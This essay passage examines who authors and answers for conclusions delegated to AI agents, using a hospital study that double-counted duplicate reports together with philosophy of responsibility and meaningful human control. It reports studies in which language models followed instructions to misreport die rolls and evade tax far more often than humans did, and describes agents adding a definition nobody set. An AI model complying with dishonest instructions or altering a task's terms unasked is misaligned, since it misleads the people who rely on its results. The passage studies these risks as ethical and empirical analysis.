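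Competition between providers should restrain prices more than bias, because users can't leave over a slant they haven't noticed, and the film reviewers were least likely to notice a slant they shared. Competition might even reward providers whose assistants agree with their customers. Stronge would go further and put tools that serve core mental functions under public or cooperative ownership. That could remove the advertisers' influence, but a government that ran these tools would have its own interests.

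People can also protect themselves to some extent. Naaman asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so he knows where an idea came from. Bhat and colleagues suggest designs with a similar aim, such as moving suggestions that might change a writer's direction into a sidebar and offering several alternatives instead of one.

AI can still sway people who answer first. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Unlike many of the writers who used an assistant, though, they knew what they had thought before the AI could influence them.

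## Who is the author of a delegated conclusion and who answers for it

The night-shift researcher signs a report to the hospital concluding that most night-time incidents follow a handover. Three months later, a ward manager asks how the study treated two reports of the same fall. The researcher doesn't know. They remember the question they set and the ten pages they received, but can't reconstruct how the agents concluded from the records that most incidents follow a handover.

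A person's signature on a delegated conclusion could mean that they reached it, or that they will answer for it if it is wrong. Usually both are true, but a newspaper editor answers for articles that other people wrote, and a minister answers for a speech by a ghostwriter.

### What makes a conclusion someone's own

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. One wishes his craving didn't move him, while the other is glad of it. Frankfurt held that, however the craving arose, it belongs to the willing addict in a way it doesn't belong to the unwilling one, because the willing addict endorses it on reflection.

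Frankfurt was writing about desires, but a similar standard would make a conclusion mine if I have thought about it and stand by it. This standard fits ordinary life, since people get most of their convictions from others and still call them their own. The researcher easily meets it, but would meet it just as easily if the agents had invented the figures.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza assess actions by the process that produced them. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises their standard as two conditions. The first is that the process responds to reasons, so that in a wide enough range of situations the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. The process fails this condition if, for example, agoraphobia keeps someone indoors even though he accepts that he ought to go out and help a stranger.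 The second is that the person has taken responsibility for the process. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, for instance, can't blame the coin for the outcome.

The researcher's decision to sign responded to reasons. If they had heard that the agents made up the figures, they would not have signed. The process that produced the word "most" responded to only some reasons. If fewer reports had mentioned handovers, the percentage would have been lower, but the agents would have counted two reports of one fall as two incidents no matter how often such duplicates occurred. So the researcher had much more control over the decision to sign than over what they signed.

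Virtue epistemology, an approach to the theory of knowledge, has a stricter requirement. It treats knowledge as an achievement, so a person knows something only if they reached the truth through their own cognitive ability rather than luck, and therefore deserve some credit for it. Pritchard (2010) argues that this view can accommodate extended cognition, because the ability has to belong to the person but doesn't have to operate inside their body.

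In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, Mr Truetemp has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there and has no idea why these beliefs come to him. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature. Although the device is inside his skull, it isn't part of how he manages his beliefs. Otto wrote his notebook, looks after it and knows why he trusts it, even though it is outside his body. On an account like Pritchard's, Otto could therefore deserve credit for a belief he gets from the notebook, while Truetemp would not deserve credit for one he gets from the device.

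A researcher using agents for the first time is closer to Truetemp, because they receive plausible sentences and can't tell what makes the sentences accurate. After a year of learning where the agents go wrong, they would be more like Otto. In this study the researcher has nothing to take credit for, because the proportion is exactly half when each incident is counted only once. Even if it had been 52%, the researcher would have had little to do with getting it right.

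The standards differ most clearly on people who sign the same report for different reasons. None of the people in this table can reconstruct the analysis.

| Who signs | Endorses it on reflection? | Did the process respond to reasons? | Would deserve credit if it were true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher, who read only the ten pages | Yes | The signing did, the analysis only partly | Very little |
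| A colleague who wrote the definitions and checked 200 records, but has forgotten the details | Yes | Both did, to a large extent | A good deal |
| A deputy who doubts the finding but signs because her director wants it | No | The signing did, the analysis only partly | None |

The colleague's case shows that being unable to reconstruct an analysis isn't decisive, since people forget the evidence for most of what they know. The researcher's problem is never having had the evidence.

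Credit and blame can also differ. The researcher may deserve a good deal of blame for the false conclusion, because they could have read 200 reports and chose not to, but they would have deserved little credit for a true one. Even the deputy, who is in no sense the author, answers for putting her name to something she doubted.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

The researcher is to blame for not looking, but it is less clear who is responsible for the agents' unforeseen choices. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. For an ordinary machine, the instructions determine who is responsible. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

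Machines that learn while they work don't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the wait, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed, and couldn't have removed such errors in advance, because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to answer for the wait, and calls this a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

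A language model doesn't usually change its parameters while it sorts reports, so the night-shift agents aren't quite like the lifts. But Matthias gives two other reasons that do apply to them. Software agents act out of their maker's sight, so the maker may not learn of a fault until much later. And nobody can properly supervise a machine that has more information than they do or works too fast to follow. Requiring an expert to verify every result wouldn't solve this. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, and points out that people want it because no expert is there.

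Still, a machine can be unpredictable without leaving a responsibility gap. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can foresee that it might bite a child, even if they can't predict which one. The researcher could likewise foresee that the agents would make some poor choices, though not which ones. Similarly, Matthias allows in a footnote that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without proper warnings. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, also argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap, and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

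In the hospital's case, there may be too many people to blame. The company that supplied the agents could have warned users about repeated records, the researcher could have looked for them, and the hospital could have asked for a second analysis before changing its shifts.

That doesn't help the ward manager, who wants an explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, including one that concerns blame and another that opens when people can't explain their actions to those affected. The hospital could discipline the researcher, and the manager still wouldn't know how the study treated the two reports.

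### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand in the debate about weapons that select their own targets. Campaigners and governments agreed that people should stay in control of such weapons, but hadn't worked out what this required. Having a person present isn't enough, because an operator can take part in an attack by pressing a button whenever a light comes on, with no idea what the weapon is aiming at.

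Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions to people who act through machines. One condition, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, and to respond differently if either were different.

A system can fail this and still give good results. One program was trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies didn't, so the program learned to recognise snow. It classified new pictures of the usual kind correctly, but it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

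The other condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept this responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The condition is not met, because nobody understands both the weapon and their own responsibility for its effects.

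The responsible person doesn't have to be there when the machine acts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. A pilot who will depend on an automatic collision-avoidance system has a duty to establish beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make this possible.

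This suggests that the ward manager would do better to ask whether the researcher understood enough about the agents when starting them. If so, the researcher could still have been in control, even though they can't reconstruct the analysis now.

A system under meaningful human control can still do harm. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he controls it.

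### Applying the conditions to ten agents

A group of agents can fail to track a person's reasons even if each agent does its job. In the researcher's case, one agent's instruction left out the exception for twelve-hour shifts. The agent followed that instruction perfectly, but what it counted no longer matched what the researcher cared about.

The other nine agents aren't much better, because they have the exception but not the reason for it. If the long-shift wards moved the start of the night shift from 20:00 to 19:00, these agents would keep counting from 20:00. An instruction to count from the start of the night team's shift would fit the researcher's reason better, at least if the agents can see the staff rotas.

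The researcher can test for tracking by changing the facts and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, they could add 50 pairs of reports to a test batch, with each pair plainly about a single fall. The count will rise by 50 if the agents track incidents and by 100 if they track reports. This test would have exposed the mistake behind "most", which a spot check of the classifications would miss.

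The study also fails the tracing condition. The company that supplies the language model may know how often the model misreads a text, but it doesn't know about this hospital or expect to answer for its shift pattern. The researcher does expect to answer for the pattern, but never read the ten instructions and assumed that every report was a separate incident. The orchestrator wrote the instructions, but isn't a person who could answer for them. Adding more agents would make the chain longer without adding anyone who understands it.

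The researcher could have met the condition without following every step. They could have read the ten instructions before the agents started, tested the agents on a few hundred reports whose correct handling they knew, and accepted in writing that they were responsible for defending the finding. They could also have made the task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that if an automated car can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could keep the car under control by giving it a separate lane. A hospital clerk could have merged the repeated reports before they reached the agents.

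It is unclear what puts someone "in the position to understand" a system. If the instructions were one click away, the researcher was arguably in that position all along. But on that reading, almost any system that keeps good records would satisfy the condition. If the condition instead required someone to understand everything the system does, hardly any user of a language model would meet it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of driving suggests a more sensible reading. They want designers to find out whether drivers are actually able and motivated to do their part when the car needs them. By that standard, it is fair to expect the researcher to read ten short instructions, but not to spend a month reading a record of every step.

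### When an aid changes the person

In the cases so far, the person has had the same abilities with or without the machine. Telakivi and colleagues consider aids that change a person's abilities, and so change what we can fairly expect of them. Their example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD. During training he has anxiety attacks in which his head feels "full of ants", and he sometimes bullies his teammates to relieve the anxiety. He means well and tries hard to resist. When he succeeds, his coach praises him, and when he fails, the coach blames the condition more than he blames Ilari.

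Ilari then gets a smartwatch that detects the physical signs of an attack, buzzes, and reminds him how to calm down. His behaviour improves so much that his teammates say he is like a different person. One could think he now deserves less praise for staying calm because it takes less effort, or just as much because his intentions haven't changed.

Telakivi and colleagues emphasise that the watch lets Ilari be a full moral agent without an extra burden. Before he had it, he needed a heroic effort to avoid hurting his teammates, so fulfilling this ordinary duty was almost more than duty required. It seems to follow that the coach should stop treating each calm session as remarkable. The coach may also blame Ilari more than before if he leaves the watch at home because he wants to fight.

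On their account, a moral agent can choose freely, work out what they ought to do in light of moral reasons, and is motivated and able to act on that conclusion. An aid can strengthen or weaken each of these. Their examples are hypothetical devices, though much of the technology exists.

| What the aid affects | An aid that strengthens it | An aid that weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Forming an intention freely | A shirt that helps Mari, who has severe borderline personality disorder, to control her impulses | A planning app that takes over so many of Reko's daily decisions that they are no longer his |
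| Sensitivity to moral reasons | A helmet that tells Riku, who can't read emotions, when he has upset someone | A memory device that gives Jari vivid memories of events that never happened |
| Carrying out the intention | A device that lifts Lisa's mood so that depression doesn't stop her from acting | A "moral enhancer" whose prompts leave Sari without any motivation of her own to do right |

Oddly, we readily say that Riku and his helmet together make up a moral agent, but we say that Reko is a moral agent whose app is getting in his way, as if the app were outside him. Telakivi and colleagues defend this difference by arguing that if certain abilities make someone a moral agent, then whatever provides those abilities is part of the agent, and whatever suppresses them is not.

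This gives a clear answer, but it makes the boundary of the person depend on how well the device works. If Reko's app helped him keep his promises until June and ran his life from July, it would have been part of him for only the first half of the year. It seems simpler to describe how the app affected his choices each month, without deciding whether it was part of him. Telakivi and colleagues themselves cite the view that the biggest questions about responsibility stay the same whether or not the device is part of the person.

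The night-shift researcher's assistant can do what Jari's device does. For example, it returned a definition with a six o'clock limit that the researcher had never set. If the researcher reasoned from that limit, having no way of knowing it was wrong would partly excuse them. How much it excused them would depend, as with Jari, on whether they chose to rely on the assistant and knew the risks. Telakivi and colleagues add that people will find such devices harder to refuse as more of society depends on them.

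Their argument concerns extenders (the A[E] case), where the device has no autonomy. The ten agents are separate parties, so they don't alter the researcher's abilities in the same way. But they let the researcher get something done without deciding exactly how, and this can affect how honestly people behave.

### Cheating by rule, example and goal

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple game. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting all sixes earned 60.

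In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program by one of three methods. The table shows how many were honest.

| Method | What the person did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll | About 95% |
| By rule | Stated which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By example | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | About 50% |
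| By goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, whatever the method, and their rates of honesty were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of cheating. To cheat by writing rules, a person has to write that a two should become a six, which feels much like lying. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to state a false number. But even writing rules made people less honest than when they reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

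The figure of 15% probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven positions, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. Someone who set the dial at random would have counted as honest only about 14% of the time, whereas someone reporting ten rolls could not so easily be counted as a cheat through carelessness. Participants had read an explanation of the dial, so most probably did think about their choice, but some may have chosen the middle as a reasonable compromise between two respectable-sounding goals. In a way this supports the explanation, because the dial lets people cheat in a way that doesn't look like cheating, even to them.

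Giving instructions in ordinary language was more like writing rules. When 390 people wrote instructions this way, about a quarter asked for some cheating, by their own account, and they asked for no more from machines than from human agents. In another game, people could evade a tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. So how people gave instructions mattered much more than whether the agent was a machine or a human.

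When the instructions called for full cheating, human agents complied in about 25% to 40% of cases, although they earned more by complying. But four language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Developers have since replaced these models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current rates may differ. The most effective safeguard was a sentence at the end of the user's request explicitly forbidding misreporting. A general reminder about honesty was much less effective for most of the models.

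A clerk may well refuse when a manager asks them to falsify a table. A manager who switches to an agent may lose this protection without noticing.

None of this makes the person who set the dial less responsible. They wanted the profit, chose a setting that would bring it, and could have chosen another. The dial only makes their intention easier to deny. The researcher can do something similar by asking the agents for the strongest possible case for overlapping the shifts, without having to tell anyone to misread a report. In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents given instructions of this kind supported a hypothesis far more often than agents given sceptical ones.

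### Why feeling in control doesn't show control

The person who set the dial can say which way they turned it, but will find it harder to say afterwards how much of the result was their own doing. People often judge this by how it felt.

In 1999 Daniel Wegner, who also developed the idea of transactive memory, published an experiment with Thalia Wheatley in which two people moved a cursor together over a screen of small pictures. One of them secretly worked for the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The other person hadn't caused these stops, but felt more strongly that they had intended them if they had heard the picture's name through headphones a few seconds earlier, which put the thought in their mind just before the stop.

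A researcher who already suspected handovers is in a similar position. They had the idea before the agents' report arrived, so the finding may feel like their own even if their suspicion didn't influence it.

Having a choice can also make people feel in control. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported that people who had picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who had been given one wanted $1.96. Picking a ticket didn't improve anyone's chance of winning. An agent that offers three plans and lets the user pick one may likewise give the user a strong feeling of control, even if all three plans make the same mistake of counting repeated reports twice.

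Automation can also weaken the sense of agency. People judge a deliberate action and its effect to be closer together in time than they are. In a 2012 study of people supervising a simulated aircraft, Bruno Berberian and colleagues found that this shortening became weaker as the autopilot did more of the work. Psychologists disagree about whether the shortening measures a sense of agency or just a belief that one thing caused another, so the result is suggestive at best.

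A person's feeling of control seems to depend on things like having thought of the result beforehand, getting what they expected and getting it quickly. A good assistant provides all of these. But whether the person actually had control depends on what would have happened if they had chosen differently, which they can't feel because it didn't happen.

Feeling responsible still matters, because people who don't feel responsible for a system may take less care with it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven worry that commanders who depend on computers will stop seeing the results as theirs. The tracing condition then fails, even if the rules name the commanders as responsible. A researcher who feels like a spectator might not bother to read the ten instructions.

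The researcher can test how much control they had by changing a definition and rerunning part of the study. For example, they could move the start of the night from 22:00 to 23:00 and rerun a batch with many incidents between those times. If the agent counts as many night-time incidents as before, the researcher's definition wasn't controlling the count.
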